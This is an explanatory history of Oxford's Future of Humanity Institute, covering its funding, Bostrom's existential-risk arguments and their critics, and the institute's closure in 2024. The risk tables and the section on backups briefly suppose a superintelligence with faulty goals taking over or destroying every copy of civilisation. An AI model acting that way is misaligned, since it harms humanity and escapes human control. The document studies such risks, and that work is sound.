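# The Future of Humanity Institute: its model of existential risk research and its closure in 2024

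## How the institute worked and who paid for it

The Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) was a research group at the University of Oxford that studied humanity's long-term prospects. Its central subject was existential risk, meaning a risk of human extinction or of a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's potential. The Swedish philosopher Nick Bostrom founded FHI in 2005, initially for three years, and it closed on 16 April 2024. It was based in Oxford's Faculty of Philosophy, but many of its staff came from computer science, mathematics, economics and other disciplines. On its first website, FHI said it meant to become "humanity's best effort at understanding and evaluating its own long-term prospects".

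Two ideas that grew up around FHI, effective altruism (EA) and longtermism, recur throughout its history. EA is a movement and research community that tries to find the most effective ways of doing good and act on them. The philosopher Toby Ord, a co-founder of EA and one of FHI's early researchers, had argued that health programmes in poor countries differ so widely in cost-effectiveness that careless choices can waste 99% of the good a budget could do. Longtermism is the view that protecting and improving the long-run future is a key moral priority. It starts from the premise that the wellbeing of people in the far future matters as much as that of people alive now. EA began with global poverty. *The Anti-Catastrophe League* (Ough, 2025) recounts how, over time, EA took up longtermism and turned much of its talent and money towards existential risk, which was already FHI's subject.

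The fullest account of the institute is its Final Report, *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024* (Sandberg, 2024), by the neuroscientist Anders Sandberg, who worked there from January 2006 until it closed. Sandberg warns that the account is neither unbiased nor complete, and describes it as an oral history from some of the members. Tom Ough, a journalist who first visited FHI in 2015, later interviewed Bostrom, Sandberg and a number of former staff, but the university answered his detailed questions only with a short statement it had already released. Both accounts therefore rest mostly on FHI's side of the story. This is a bigger problem for claims about how well the institute worked than for claims about its funding, because the funders published their own figures.

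### Finding a topic and handing it on

Sandberg describes a procedure that FHI repeated with one subject after another. Members looked for a question that seemed important for humanity's future and that hardly anybody was working on. They then tried to show that progress was possible, often with a first paper or report that set out the basic concepts. If that went well, they drew up a research agenda, held workshops and attracted people from other fields. Once work on the topic could continue elsewhere, FHI was supposed to move on to another.

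Whole brain emulation, the idea of copying the functional structure of a brain into software, is a small example. FHI held a workshop on it in May 2007 and published a roadmap of the necessary technology in 2008. Researchers elsewhere took up the work, and many of the original participants met again in Oxford in 2023 to review its progress. Sandberg concedes that the field has stayed small.

AI governance, the study of how societies should manage the arrival of powerful AI, went much further. The political scientist Allan Dafoe joined in 2017 to start a programme on it, a research agenda followed in 2018, and the group grew into FHI's largest team. In 2021 it left Oxford and became the independent Centre for the Governance of AI. This is probably the model's greatest success, though under the model a topic was meant to leave once it had matured, and Sandberg writes that the team left to escape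 restrictions imposed by the Faculty's administration.

FHI had a rule for choosing topics almost from the start. In April 2006 Bostrom wrote that FHI would concentrate on questions "amenable to analysis" where new insights would most improve humanity's ability to navigate its future. By 2016 FHI had turned this into three tests, listed on its website: a question had to be critically important, unduly neglected, and open to some line of attack. Effective altruists use nearly the same tests to choose between causes.

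### Short contracts and few duties

Bostrom wanted researchers to spend as much of their time as possible thinking. They did not have to teach, and the pressure to publish in the usual academic forms fell over the years. They held very few planning meetings and mostly met to discuss ideas or present research, often informally. Bostrom told Ough that he saw his staff as jewels and wanted to build a setting around them with the fewest possible distractions. A small group of administrators, some of them heavily overqualified, handled the university's paperwork. One had a law doctorate from Yale and began as an unpaid intern doing office chores.

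Contracts ran for two or three years. Sandberg says this was because dismissing anyone at Oxford is practically impossible, so fixed-term contracts were the only way to take a chance on unusual candidates and still part with those who did not fit. He estimates, apparently from memory, that FHI offered extensions to "maybe about 30%" of the people it hired. He also thinks the arrangement selected for people who loved the work over "careerists".

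The philosopher Richard Chappell objected to that last point when the Final Report came out. He accepted short contracts as a way to try out untested junior researchers. But a mid-career academic, especially one with a family, is unlikely to leave a tenured post for a job that may end in two years, and Chappell saw no reason to call such a person a careerist. The objection seems right. An institute that mid-career researchers have reason to avoid will be short of people to supervise junior staff, which may help explain a weakness noticed by FHI's largest donor, Open Philanthropy. This EA-inspired funder, since renamed Coefficient Giving, is backed by the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. In *Future of Humanity Institute — General Support* (2017), its staff worried that junior researchers got little attention from a "principal investigator", the senior figure who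 normally directs a research team. They added that Bostrom gave junior staff relatively little guidance, apparently by choice.

### From three researchers to forty staff

In its first years FHI had only three salaried researchers besides Bostrom. Its first major project was ENHANCE, an EU-funded study of the ethics of human enhancement that ran from 2006 to 2008. The Oxford group worked on the improvement of mental abilities. By its own count, FHI produced 40 journal papers between November 2005 and July 2007, although Sandberg acknowledges that a fair amount of the work may have been done more to satisfy the grants than to advance the institute's mission.

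FHI's turn to AI came largely out of a book that Bostrom began in 2009. He was writing about existential risk in general, but the chapter on AI grew into *Superintelligence* (2014), a bestseller about machines that far exceed human intelligence. FHI held its first conference devoted to AI in January 2011 and hired two technical AI safety researchers, Stuart Armstrong and Daniel Dewey, in 2011 and 2012. Work on enhancement was winding down by then, because existential risk and AI looked more urgent and the academic debate on enhancement had settled into fixed positions.

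After *Superintelligence*, FHI could afford to grow, and it added teams on AI governance and biosecurity. From 2018 the Research Scholars Programme, under the mathematician Owen Cotton-Barratt, gave young researchers two years at the institute, and FHI began to fund doctoral students across the university. Just before the pandemic it had around 40 staff, not counting interns and visitors. In 2020 the Faculty froze FHI's hiring and fundraising, which reversed the growth. Ough reports that by June 2022 the headcount had fallen back to its 2017 level.

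### The accounts

The first money came from James Martin, a computer entrepreneur who had become a futurist. In 2005 Martin gave Oxford more than £70m, then the largest gift in its history, and a small portion of it started FHI by way of what is now the Oxford Martin School. These are the main sums that Sandberg lists:

| Source | Amount | Period or year of award | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oxford Martin School | £1.3m | 2006–2012 | Founding grant and extensions |
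| Oxford Martin School | £1.2m | 2012–2014 | Long-range technological change |
| Amlin, a reinsurer | £0.9m | 2013–2016 | Systemic risk in insurance models |
| Private donors | £760,000 | Before 2016 | Donations |
| Future of Life Institute | $1.8m | 2015 | AI safety and policy |
| European Research Council | €2m | 2015 | Decisions under radical uncertainty |
| Open Philanthropy | £1.6m | 2017 | General support |
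| Open Philanthropy | Up to £13.3m | 2018 | AI, biosecurity, macrostrategy, training |

The figure for the 2017 grant matches the funder's own, £1,620,452. The 2018 figure is a maximum. Open Philanthropy's *Future of Humanity Institute — Work on Global Catastrophic Risks* gives the total as "up to" £13,428,434 over three years. The funder had committed $12,250,810 of this, roughly £9m to £10m, by its last update in January 2021, and the rest depended on successful hiring. The sum guaranteed at the start was £6m, according to the Oxford Martin School's *£13.3m boost for Oxford’s Future of Humanity Institute* (2018). The grant was still the largest donation the Faculty of Philosophy had ever received, though FHI never spent a large part of it.

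Sources differ on the money FHI received from the Future of Life Institute, a Boston organisation that funds work on keeping AI beneficial. The Guardian reports £1m from Elon Musk, while Sandberg gives $1.8m. Both figures come from the same round of grants. The largest grant listed in the Future of Life Institute's *$11M AI safety research program launched* is $1.5m, about £1m at the time, for a research centre under Bostrom. FHI shared this grant with the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at Cambridge, according to the Oxford Martin School's *£1 million grant for research into long-term impacts of artificial intelligence* (2015). Two smaller grants in the same round went to the FHI researchers Owen Cotton-Barratt and Owain Evans, and the three grants together presumably make up the $1.8m.

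If so, the total slightly overstates what FHI received. It includes Cambridge's share and $119,670 for Cotton-Barratt, whom the Future of Life Institute's *Decision-relevant uncertainty in AI safety* lists under the Centre for Effective Altruism. Musk was also not the only source of the money. Open Philanthropy recommended $1,186,000 for the same round, about a sixth of the nearly $7m awarded.

Sandberg also splits FHI's funding for the whole period from 2005 to 2016 into 60% from the Martin School, 20% from Amlin and 20% from private donors. These shares fit only the first four rows of the table, which total about £4.2m. They leave out the EU money for ENHANCE, the European Research Council's €2m and the 2015 grants for AI. The 2015 money may be missing because FHI will have spent much of it after 2016, but that cannot explain the absence of ENHANCE. The split includes no research grants,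 yet in March 2017 Open Philanthropy put FHI's income at around £1m a year and said most of its funding came from academic grants.

Open Philanthropy gave more than the table shows. Its grants database lists eight awards to FHI, worth about $20.4m in total. They include $939,263 for doctoral positions and $1,586,224 for research scholars, both in 2020, and $3.1m for early-career researchers in 2021. A further $400,000 for administration went through an EA charity, Effective Ventures Foundation UK. The eight awards total about six times what the Martin School gave.

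### What the money did to the research

FHI's members believed that restricted funding pulled them away from the work that mattered and that unrestricted funding left them free to do it. Sandberg quotes an appeal to private donors whose writer complained that FHI had to "chase academic funding pots" and therefore do some less relevant work. People asking for unrestricted money have a reason to complain about restricted money, but the ENHANCE project supports the complaint to some extent. Sandberg recalls that the team produced the "deliverables" the project required and used it to shelter work on the questions they really cared about.

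Amlin paid FHI to study whether reinsurers' reliance on the same leading models of catastrophe risk could create a systemic risk like the one behind the financial crisis of 2007–8. If a shared model is wrong, many companies make the same mistake at once. FHI helped to produce a scoring system for such risk in 2015 and later handed the research to a collaboration with another Oxford institute. Sandberg calls the work useful but "not a natural fit", though it was perhaps closer to FHI's other research than that suggests. He and Ord had already published on how errors in a model can swamp an estimate of a very unlikely disaster, and Amlin's question was a related commercial problem.

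The European Research Council's grant fits FHI's account less well. The Oxford Martin School's *€2 million for research into decisions on catastrophic threats* (2015) describes a project in which Bostrom's team would look for a better guide than the precautionary principle to threats that are speculative but potentially catastrophic. This was close to FHI's central aim, and an academic funder paid for it. Sandberg observes that such funders prefer work with prestige, a track record and a clear disciplinary home, and that FHI began with none of these. By 2015 it had at least the first two. FHI's early detours were therefore probably due as much to its obscurity as to its type of funding.

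Sandberg credits "generous and unrestricted funding" from Open Philanthropy with letting FHI expand in the directions it thought best. That description fits the 2017 grant. FHI planned to add £1m of it to its reserves of about £327,000 so that it could make job offers without waiting to hear about the next grant. The description fits the 2018 grant less well, because Open Philanthropy intended that money for work on AI, biosecurity and macrostrategy (FHI's name for the study of how present actions bear on humanity's long-term outcomes). The largest parts were for the scholars programme, biosecurity research and AI governance. If FHI still felt free to choose its direction, that was probably because it and Open Philanthropy wanted the same things.

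Open Philanthropy and FHI were close. In its 2017 assessment, Open Philanthropy praised FHI's researchers for "values aligned with effective altruism" and cited the growth of the EA community as one reason for its interest. Nick Beckstead, who investigated the 2017 and 2018 grants, had earlier co-written FHI reports, including one for the Amlin project. For the 2020 scholars grant, Open Philanthropy's *Future of Humanity Institute — Research Scholars Programme* names a "Committee for Effective Altruism Support" as the investigator. Open Philanthropy's staff still had reservations, including the lack of supervision, FHI's limited expertise in machine learning and biotechnology, and a dependence on Bostrom so heavy that extra money might bring diminishing returns. These were doubts about execution, though, and donor and institute already agreed that existential risk deserved the money.

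Sandberg says that EA also influenced how FHI chose its topics, favouring those with the greatest "counterfactual impact", meaning the difference between what happens with FHI's work and what would have happened without it. EA seems to have strengthened a habit that FHI already had, since Bostrom wrote down a similar rule in 2006, three years before Ord and William MacAskill, EA's other Oxford founder, first met. FHI's turn to AI was also under way by 2011, before Open Philanthropy's first grant to the institute in 2016. Effective altruists, in turn, took much of their interest in existential risk from FHI.

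The donor's influence is more visible in the balance of FHI's work. AI governance, biosecurity and the training of young researchers grew fastest in the years when Open Philanthropy was paying for them. Relying on one sympathetic funder also removed a discipline that FHI had disliked. In its early years, FHI had to persuade outsiders, such as grant panels and insurers, that a project was worth funding, and the Martin School pressed its institutes to say how their research could change the world. Niel Bowerman, a former assistant director, told Ough that the Faculty's currency was peer-reviewed papers in prestigious journals, while FHI's was "cool ideas that could improve the world". Ough adds that the gap widened as FHI attracted money with fewer obligations. From 2017, its largest funder valued ideas in much the same way as FHI did, so FHI had less and less need of peer-reviewed papers to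 fund its staff.

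## Bostrom's research programme and its methods

Bostrom (2002) introduced the central idea of FHI's research in *Existential Risks*, published while he was at Yale, three years before the institute was founded. He sorted risks by scope, meaning how many people they threaten, and intensity, meaning how badly each person would suffer. Scope could be personal, local or global, and intensity either endurable or terminal, giving six categories. A life sentence in prison is personal and terminal, a genocide is local and terminal, and a worldwide recession is global but endurable. Existential risks are those that are both global and terminal, whether they end in extinction or in a permanent loss of potential.

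For Bostrom, permanence matters as much as scale. He classed a conventional world war as endurable, and even a Nazi-style empire if it lasted only a decade, because humanity could eventually recover. He also held that risk depends on what people know at the time. Before the first atomic test, some people worried that the bomb might ignite the atmosphere. This turned out to be physically impossible, but he still counted the test as an existential risk because nobody could be sure beforehand.

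Bostrom then divided existential risks into four classes based on whether humanity reaches "posthumanity", a society of beings with far greater mental and physical capacities than ours. Eleven years later, *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (Bostrom, 2013) replaced them with four plainer classes.

| Class in 2002 | What happens | Example from 2002 | Nearest class in 2013 |
|---|---|---|---|
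| Bang | Sudden extinction, by accident or on purpose | An engineered virus | Human extinction |
| Crunch | Humanity survives but never becomes posthuman | A world government that stops technological progress | Permanent stagnation |
| Shriek | Posthumanity arrives, but in a narrow and mostly undesirable form | A superintelligence with faulty goals takes over | Flawed realisation |
| Whimper | A posthuman civilisation gradually loses what people value | Evolution favours efficiency over everything else | Subsequent ruination |

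The newer classes are defined in terms of technological maturity, roughly the point at which a civilisation has nearly all the productive power and control over nature that it could feasibly get. Bostrom also revised the grid, replacing intensity with "severity" and extending scope through time, up to "pan-generational" risks that affect all future generations.

Both versions depend on a judgement about what a good future is. Under either version, a humanity that lived contentedly for ever at its present level of technology would have suffered an existential catastrophe. In *Extinction of the human species*, a review of the research, ÓhÉigeartaigh and Higgins (2025) report the criticism that Bostrom's desirable futures owe a lot to transhumanism, the movement for enhancing human beings through technology, and that most people would probably not share them. The criticism has little force against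 extinction, which is bad on most moral views, but it applies to the other three classes.

In 2002 Bostrom thought it would be misguided to put the probability of existential disaster below 25%. He called this a subjective opinion and set no date, so no number of years without a disaster could refute it. He also ranked the "bangs", or sudden extinction disasters, roughly by likelihood. Deliberate misuse of nanotechnology came first, ahead of nuclear war. Badly programmed superintelligence came fourth, just behind the possibility that we live in a computer simulation that gets shut down. By 2020 the order had changed a lot. ÓhÉigeartaigh and Higgins recount that Toby Ord's *The Precipice* put the risk of existential catastrophe in the coming century at about one in six, with AI alone contributing one in ten. They add that it is reasonable to see some guesswork in such figures.

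### The argument for priority

The 2002 paper ends with maxipok, the rule that people acting for humanity as a whole should maximise the probability of an okay outcome, one without existential catastrophe. Bostrom offered it as a rule of thumb because there are other moral aims. He distinguished it from maximin, the rule of choosing the action whose worst possible result is least bad. Some risk of extinction remains whatever anyone does, so a follower of maximin would have to assume that extinction is coming and might as well enjoy the time left.

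Most of the case for maxipok comes from a calculation about delay. In *Astronomical Waste*, Bostrom (2003) assumed that the Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes ours, contains about 10¹³ stars and that each could support 10¹⁰ people. The region could then hold 10²³ people at a time, so every second of delay in settling it loses more than 10¹³ potential lives.

For a utilitarian, safety matters far more than speed, even though delay wastes part of the future. Galaxies last for billions of years, while any delay that people can realistically affect lasts for years or decades. If the usable future is a billion years long, a delay of 10 million years loses 1% of it, which equals the expected loss from one extra percentage point of existential risk.

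Together with the 2013 paper, this gives an argument with five premises:

1. Humanity's future could contain a vast number of worthwhile lives.
2. Those lives count fully, however distant they are, and creating them is good.
3. An existential catastrophe would destroy nearly all of that value.
4. People alive now can make such a catastrophe less likely.
5. The value of doing so is the reduction in probability multiplied by the value at stake, however small the reduction.

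Bostrom's best-known calculation leaves out space settlement and digital minds. If Earth stays habitable for another billion years and supports a billion people at a time, each living for a century, there will be 10¹⁶ future lives. Cutting existential risk by one millionth of one percentage point, or 10⁻⁸, would then have the same expected value as saving a hundred million people (10¹⁶ × 10⁻⁸ = 10⁸).

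Multiplying probabilities by the number of lives at stake is controversial when the probabilities are tiny. By this rule, a one-in-a-trillion chance of securing 10³⁰ lives is better than saving a million people for certain, and many people take that as a reason to doubt the rule. The problem is smaller for the world as a whole, because if the total risk really is 25%, reducing it to 24% changes the probability by a full percentage point. The problem is greater for a single grant or research paper, which might raise or lower the risk by only 10⁻⁸. Nobody could measure such an effect or be confident that it was an improvement.

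The rule can also justify drastic measures. In 2002 Bostrom argued that states might have to use force against a country that refused to regulate a technology able to destroy the biosphere. He limited this to cases where inaction would probably end in catastrophe, but if the probability of a catastrophe is multiplied by its stakes, a lower probability would seem to be enough when the stakes are this large.

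Bostrom also considered the "person-affecting" view, on which our duties are to people who exist now or will exist anyway. On this view, extinction would be bad mainly because it would cut about 40 years from each of some six billion lives. He accepted that existential risk would then be very important but not completely dominant, comparable to poverty and disease. If there is even a 1% chance that some people now alive will live to enjoy a settled galaxy, the stakes become enormous again, but speed matters too, because those people must not die of old age first. The person-affecting view therefore does not directly imply maxipok.

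Discounting the future is another way to avoid the argument's conclusion. Bostrom thought the conclusion could still hold with some discounting, but only if the rate was very low or fell over time. At a constant rate of 0.1% a year, an endless future with a steady population counts for only as much as 1,000 undiscounted years.

### Thorstad's objections to the arithmetic

In *Mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, a series of blog posts based on a paper of the same name, the philosopher David Thorstad grants much of the moral theory but argues that the usual calculations overstate the value of reducing risk.

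His first objection concerns cumulative risk. The 10¹⁶ lives are spread over 10 million centuries, so the calculation requires a reduction in the total risk over that whole period, but people today mostly influence the risk in their own century. If the risk per century is constant, it must be below about two in a million for humanity to have even a 10⁻⁸ chance of lasting the full billion years. If it is any higher, removing this century's risk entirely would not raise that chance by 10⁻⁸.

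Another mistake, in his view, is to ignore background risk, the danger that remains in later centuries after people have dealt with today's. If each century holds v lives and carries a constant risk r, surviving the present one is worth v/r lives on average. With a billion lives per century and, for illustration, Ord's one in six as the risk in every century, the expected future is six billion lives, and a 10⁻⁸ cut in this century's risk is worth 60 lives instead of a hundred million.

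Thorstad also objects that such estimates assume large future populations without accounting for whether people will choose to have enough children. This objection weakens the supercluster figures more than the 10¹⁶ estimate, which requires only a billion people at a time, far fewer than are alive today.

The main reply is that risk will not stay constant. Bostrom had already suggested that humankind may be approaching "a critical phase in its career", and *The case for reducing existential risks*, published by the EA careers charity 80,000 Hours, describes the present as the start of the most dangerous epoch in history. If the danger is temporary, humanity could have a very long future after surviving it. But the reply also requires later risk to be very low. For humanity to last a billion years on average, risk would have to fall to about one in 10 million per century and stay there. Bostrom's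 reasons for expecting greater safety, such as a superintelligence that helps to manage other threats, are speculative.

A defender does not have to be certain of such a safe future, since even a one-in-a-thousand chance of it leaves the 10⁻⁸ reduction worth about 100,000 lives. However, the argument then relies on two small probabilities. Thorstad's objections seem to succeed against the claim that the sum is conservative. They do much less to weaken the case for preventing a disaster that could kill everyone now alive, because that case does not depend on the distant future.

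### When a safety argument may be wrong

A change of 10⁻⁸ in a probability is too small to observe, so any such figure has to come from an argument, and arguments contain mistakes. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, worked out what this means for reports that put the risk of a catastrophe at, say, one in a billion. That figure is the probability of catastrophe if the report's argument is sound. Let X be the catastrophe and A the argument's being sound. The probability that decision-makers need is:

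P(X) = P(X given A) × P(A) + P(X given not A) × P(not A)

Suppose a safety review puts the chance that a new experiment causes a disaster at 1 in 100 million. Suppose also that one such review in 200 has a serious flaw, and that if this one does, the chance of disaster is 1 in 10,000. The case where the review is sound then adds about 0.00000001 to the total risk, and the case where it is flawed adds 0.0000005. The total is roughly 1 in 2 million, about 50 times the review's figure, and nearly all of it comes from the possibility of a flaw. If the review had put the risk at 10%, allowing for a flaw would hardly have changed the estimate.

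Ord and colleagues broke soundness into three parts. A sound argument needs an adequate theory (T), an adequate model based on it (M) and correct calculations (C), so the probability that an argument is sound is P(A) = P(T) × P(M given T) × P(C). They gave historical examples of each kind of failure. Lord Kelvin estimated the Earth's age at 20 to 40 million years because the physics of his day did not include radioactivity. The designers of the Castle Bravo nuclear test in 1954 expected 4 to 8 megatons and got 15, because their model neglected the contribution of lithium-7. In 1999 NASA lost a Mars probe because one piece of software used imperial units and another expected metric. As a rough guide to how often arguments fail, they cited an estimate that journals would retract between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 biomedical papers if all of them received the scrutiny given to papers in the top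 journals.

The test case was the particle collider. Physicists had estimated a risk of less than two in a billion per year that one American collider would produce "strange matter" able to convert the whole Earth. Their argument had about 30 steps. If each step had a 1-in-10,000 chance of error, the chance of a flaw somewhere would be 0.3%, far higher than the estimated risk. The argument did have a gap, because it relied partly on the Earth's survival so far. In 2005 Bostrom and the physicist Max Tegmark pointed out that observers can only find themselves on a planet that has survived. Their corrected estimate was below one in a trillion per year, so the collider was safe by their figures, but by then it had been running for five years with a flawed safety report.

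An error could have made the risk look too high, but a starting figure of one in a billion leaves far more room for the true risk to be higher than lower. The bigger weakness, which Ord and colleagues acknowledge, is that nobody knows how to set P(X given not A). In the invented example, the answer depends almost entirely on the guess of 1 in 10,000, and a guess of one in a billion would make the problem disappear. The method can show that a reassuring number lacks support, but it is not much good at producing a better one.

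It suggests strengthening a safety case by adding independent arguments. A review of whether the Large Hadron Collider could make dangerous black holes gave three such arguments: the black holes would evaporate; any stable ones would probably keep an electric charge that makes them easy to rule out; and stable, neutral ones capable of quickly consuming the Earth would already have destroyed stars that astronomers can still see.

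### Bounding the natural risk of extinction

FHI's other main method starts from the fact that humans are still here. Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall (2019), in *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction*, assumed that natural hazards give humanity a constant extinction rate μ per year. The probability of surviving t years is then e^(−μt), which falls quickly as μ rises. They looked for the rate at which surviving 200,000 years, the approximate age of the oldest modern human fossils in Ethiopia, would be a one-in-a-million fluke:

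e^(−200,000μ) = 10⁻⁶, so μ = 13.8 / 200,000 = 0.000069, or about 1 in 14,000 a year

Anything higher would make our survival even harder to explain. A less strict standard, with survival as a one-in-ten event, gives a tighter bound, as does an earlier starting point.

| Starting point | Years survived | Annual risk almost certainly below | Annual risk probably below |
|---|---|---|---|
| Modern human fossils, Ethiopia | 200,000 | 1 in 14,000 | 1 in 87,000 |
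| Early human fossils, Morocco | 315,000 | 1 in 23,000 | 1 in 137,000 |
| Origin of the genus *Homo* | 2 million | 1 in 140,000 | 1 in 870,000 |

This approach covers every natural hazard at once, including those nobody has thought of, but it faces the problem of observation selection, which also affected the collider report. Nobody can observe the extinction of their own species, so anyone who checks the record will find that their ancestors survived, however dangerous the world was. Bostrom had warned in 2002 against treating humanity's past survival as proof of resilience.

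Snyder-Beattie and colleagues responded by modelling how observers arise. They supposed that early humans had to take some further step, such as developing language or science, before they could study their own past. They then asked how likely a 200,000-year record would be among only those lineages that took the step before dying out. If extinction usually strikes within about 1,000 years and the step takes a million years on average, almost every lineage dies out first. The few that succeed take the step unusually early, after about 1,000 years, and so look back on a short history. A long history is therefore still evidence against a high extinction rate. In their simplest model, correcting for this selection effect moves the strict bound only from 1 in 14,000 to about 1 in 12,000.

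The correction fails if the step requires a fixed period of nearly 200,000 years. Every lineage with observers would then have a long record, so a long record would be almost no evidence about the risk. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues find this implausible because biological and cultural change depends heavily on chance. They point out that signs of modern behaviour appeared in parts of Africa 164,000 years ago but became widespread in Europe and western Asia only about 45,000 years ago. This evidence is suggestive, but it comes from a single species.

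Their better evidence is indirect. Other species' extinctions would not have stopped us from existing to count them, so those records are less affected by the same bias. Mammal species die out at a rate of at most about 1.8 per million years, well within the strict bound, and *Homo erectus* lasted more than 1.7 million years. One estimate of the rate of large volcanic eruptions, about one every 17,000 years, comes close to the bound, but the eruption of Toba 74,000 years ago left little sign of a wider die-off.

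None of this supports a billion-year future. The past 541 million years had 18 mass extinctions, an average of one every 30 million years. At that rate, humanity would have to survive more than 30 of them. Technology might make that possible, but there is no evidence in the fossil record that it will.

The bound also does not limit the risk from dangers that our ancestors did not face. Nuclear weapons have existed for about 80 years. By the looser standard, the same formula applied to those years rules out only an annual extinction risk above roughly 3%. To argue that human-made risks are greater, Snyder-Beattie and colleagues used President Kennedy's estimate that the chance of nuclear war during the Cuban Missile Crisis was between one in three and even. If one nuclear war in 1,000 caused extinction, the extinction risk that year was over four times their strict bound. This comparison depends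 on the one in 1,000 figure, which is an assumption. Sandberg says that the paper makes a strong case that human-made risk is higher. That may well be true, but the paper's data cover only natural risk.

ÓhÉigeartaigh and Higgins cite a warning from the risk researcher Seth Baum that the estimate of natural risk leaves out how old hazards interact with the fragile systems of modern civilisation. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues acknowledge similar cases, such as a disease spread by air travel or a small asteroid impact that a government mistakes for a nuclear attack.

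### Macrostrategy

In its later years FHI grouped much of this work under the name macrostrategy. Sandberg says that a lot of it consisted of looking for crucial considerations, which are facts or arguments that would radically change which course of action looks best. He compares finding one to realising that you have been holding the map upside down. In "Astronomical Waste", for example, the losses from delay seem to favour faster technological progress, but the risk of never getting there at all reverses that conclusion.

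Nobody can tell when they have found the last crucial consideration. If one overlooked argument reversed the advice, another might reverse it again. Researchers who take the idea seriously should therefore have limited confidence in any specific recommendation, including their own. The search can still be useful, but this uncertainty favours steps that look good under many different assumptions over bold ones that depend on a long argument.

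Some of the macrostrategy work was mathematical. Sandberg describes a result showing that a civilisation could survive indefinitely by making backups of itself, even if the number of backups grew surprisingly slowly. If each backup independently has a probability p of failing in a given period, all n fail together with probability pⁿ, which shrinks very fast as n increases. The result is only as certain as its assumptions, and a major one, independence, may not hold because a hostile superintelligence might destroy every copy. FHI also asked whether societies become more likely to collapse as they age, which historical data can help answer.

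New fossils or better records of past eruptions could similarly tighten or undermine the natural extinction bound. Researchers can also estimate part of the formula in "Probing the Improbable" by counting how often published calculations turn out to be wrong. They still have to rely on judgement for the probability of disaster once a safety argument has failed, as Bostrom did for his 25%. The most important part of the case for giving maxipok priority rests on argument alone, because no observation could settle whether the loss of people who never exist counts in the same way as the deaths of people who do.

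## The conflict with Oxford's Faculty of Philosophy

FHI had to hire through the university and receive its grants through an account within the Faculty of Philosophy. Several former staff told Ough that relations with the Faculty worsened from 2018. The institute closed in 2024.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 2018 | Chris Timpson becomes chair of the Faculty; FHI wins its largest grant and starts the Research Scholars Programme |
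| 2020 | The freeze on hiring and fundraising begins |
| 2021 | The AI governance team leaves Oxford |
| August 2021 | Owen Cotton-Barratt, head of the scholars programme, resigns and criticises Bostrom's management |
| November 2022 | FTX, the cryptocurrency exchange of the EA donor Sam Bankman-Fried, collapses |
| January 2023 | Bostrom apologises for a racist email he wrote in 1996; the university suspends and investigates him |
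| August 2023 | The university clears Bostrom |
| Late 2023 | The Faculty decides not to renew the remaining contracts |
| 16 April 2024 | FHI closes |

### The freeze and what followed

In its closing statement, the Future of Humanity Institute wrote that the Faculty had imposed the freeze on hiring and fundraising, starting in 2020. Ough dates it to late 2020 and attributes it to the university. Ough found that negotiations occasionally eased the freeze, and at least one researcher joined as late as October 2021. Open Philanthropy's 2021 grant for early-career researchers is also hard to reconcile with a complete ban on fundraising, unless the parties had arranged it earlier.

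The freeze cannot have been a complete surprise to FHI, though Ough describes it as a shock. One veteran told him that in 2019 the staff had collected ideas in a shared document about what might destroy the institute. Many of them suggested administrative trouble, and one specific suggestion was a hiring freeze.

FHI's policy of employing people on short contracts made the freeze much more damaging. In a personal essay, *Thoughts at the End of an Era* (2024), Sandberg conceded that these contracts "really bit us once we could not hire". Suppose that 40 people hold three-year contracts with evenly spread end dates. About 13 contracts end each year, and if the institute extends 30% of them, Sandberg's rough figure for FHI, about nine people leave and cannot be replaced. FHI therefore could not sit out a freeze of several years as a department of permanent staff could.

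Sandberg says that part of the 2018 grant went unspent, first because the Faculty had limited capacity to process appointments and then because of the freeze. He does not give the sum, but by January 2021 Open Philanthropy had yet to commit about £3.5m to £4.5m of the £13.4m maximum. In the online discussion of Sandberg's report, one participant assumed that FHI had at least £10m in the bank in 2020. That is probably too high, since FHI would have had to receive nearly all the committed money and spend almost none of it.

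By 2022 the institute could no longer update its own website. Tanya Singh, who had held several senior operations jobs and sometimes worked 22 hours a day, left that June. According to Ough, the Faculty replaced her with a part-time administrator who worked a fraction of her hours.

That summer Bankman-Fried seemed to offer a way out. He and his allies, based in the Bahamas, were planning to give large sums to longtermist causes, and many people travelled there from Oxford, including FHI staff. Ord was apparently one of the few reluctant to get involved. FTX collapsed in November (Ough says October), and the fraud damaged the reputation of everyone associated with Bankman-Fried, including FHI.

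Two months later, Bostrom published an email he had sent to a transhumanist mailing list in 1996, when he was 23. Émile P. Torres, a longtermist turned critic, had found it, and Bostrom had learned that Torres was likely to publish it. He wrote in the email that black people were "more stupid" than white people, offering this as an example of the blunt style he liked and adding that he thought it was true. He denied disliking black people, but used a racial slur to show how he expected others to hear the sentence. Bostrom said he had first apologised within 24 hours of sending the email.

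In the new apology, Bostrom called the email "disgusting" and repudiated it. He wrote that unequal access to education, nutrition and health care was unfair and sometimes led to differences in cognitive ability. He did not say whether genes also contributed to differences between groups, writing only that this was not his area of expertise. Some FHI staff disapproved of the apology, and a former colleague called it "insensitive". Torres and other critics saw the email and the apology as evidence that eugenics lay behind longtermism.

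During the investigation Bostrom could not contact his colleagues or do any work for FHI. Ough heard that when the staff asked the university about the institute's future, it refused to discuss the subject because it was a matter for the director. In August 2023 a representative told Bostrom that the university did not consider him a racist and thought his apology sincere.

The Faculty announced its decision on the contracts a few months later. Even so, Lewis Hammond, an AI researcher who had joined in 2019, learned that FHI was closing when a university IT worker came to his desk in March 2024 and told him to return his computer. Bostrom was in the Alps working on a book. He told Ough that the end was a relief, because he had expected the Faculty to let the institute "bleed out".

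### FHI's complaints about the Faculty

Sandberg blames "a gradual suffocation by Faculty bureaucracy". His best-known example is a small grant that took 308 emails to reach FHI's account, even after the funder and the university had approved it. Carrick Flynn, the administrator who dealt with those emails, confirmed the number in the discussion of Sandberg's report. This is good evidence that one grant went badly, but weaker evidence about the Faculty, because no one counted the emails for a typical grant elsewhere in Oxford.

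Hiring caused more serious trouble. Sandberg writes that FHI found it nearly impossible to appoint senior people from outside philosophy. Candidates without a conventional academic background were also very hard to hire, and he says this sometimes kept out people from under-represented groups. A former member of the team told Ough FHI lost one recruit because the Faculty moved too slowly. Bostrom thought the Faculty's habits came from being a stable teaching department, which appoints someone to teach ancient philosophy and looks for a successor 40 years later. FHI wanted to be able to change direction every few years.

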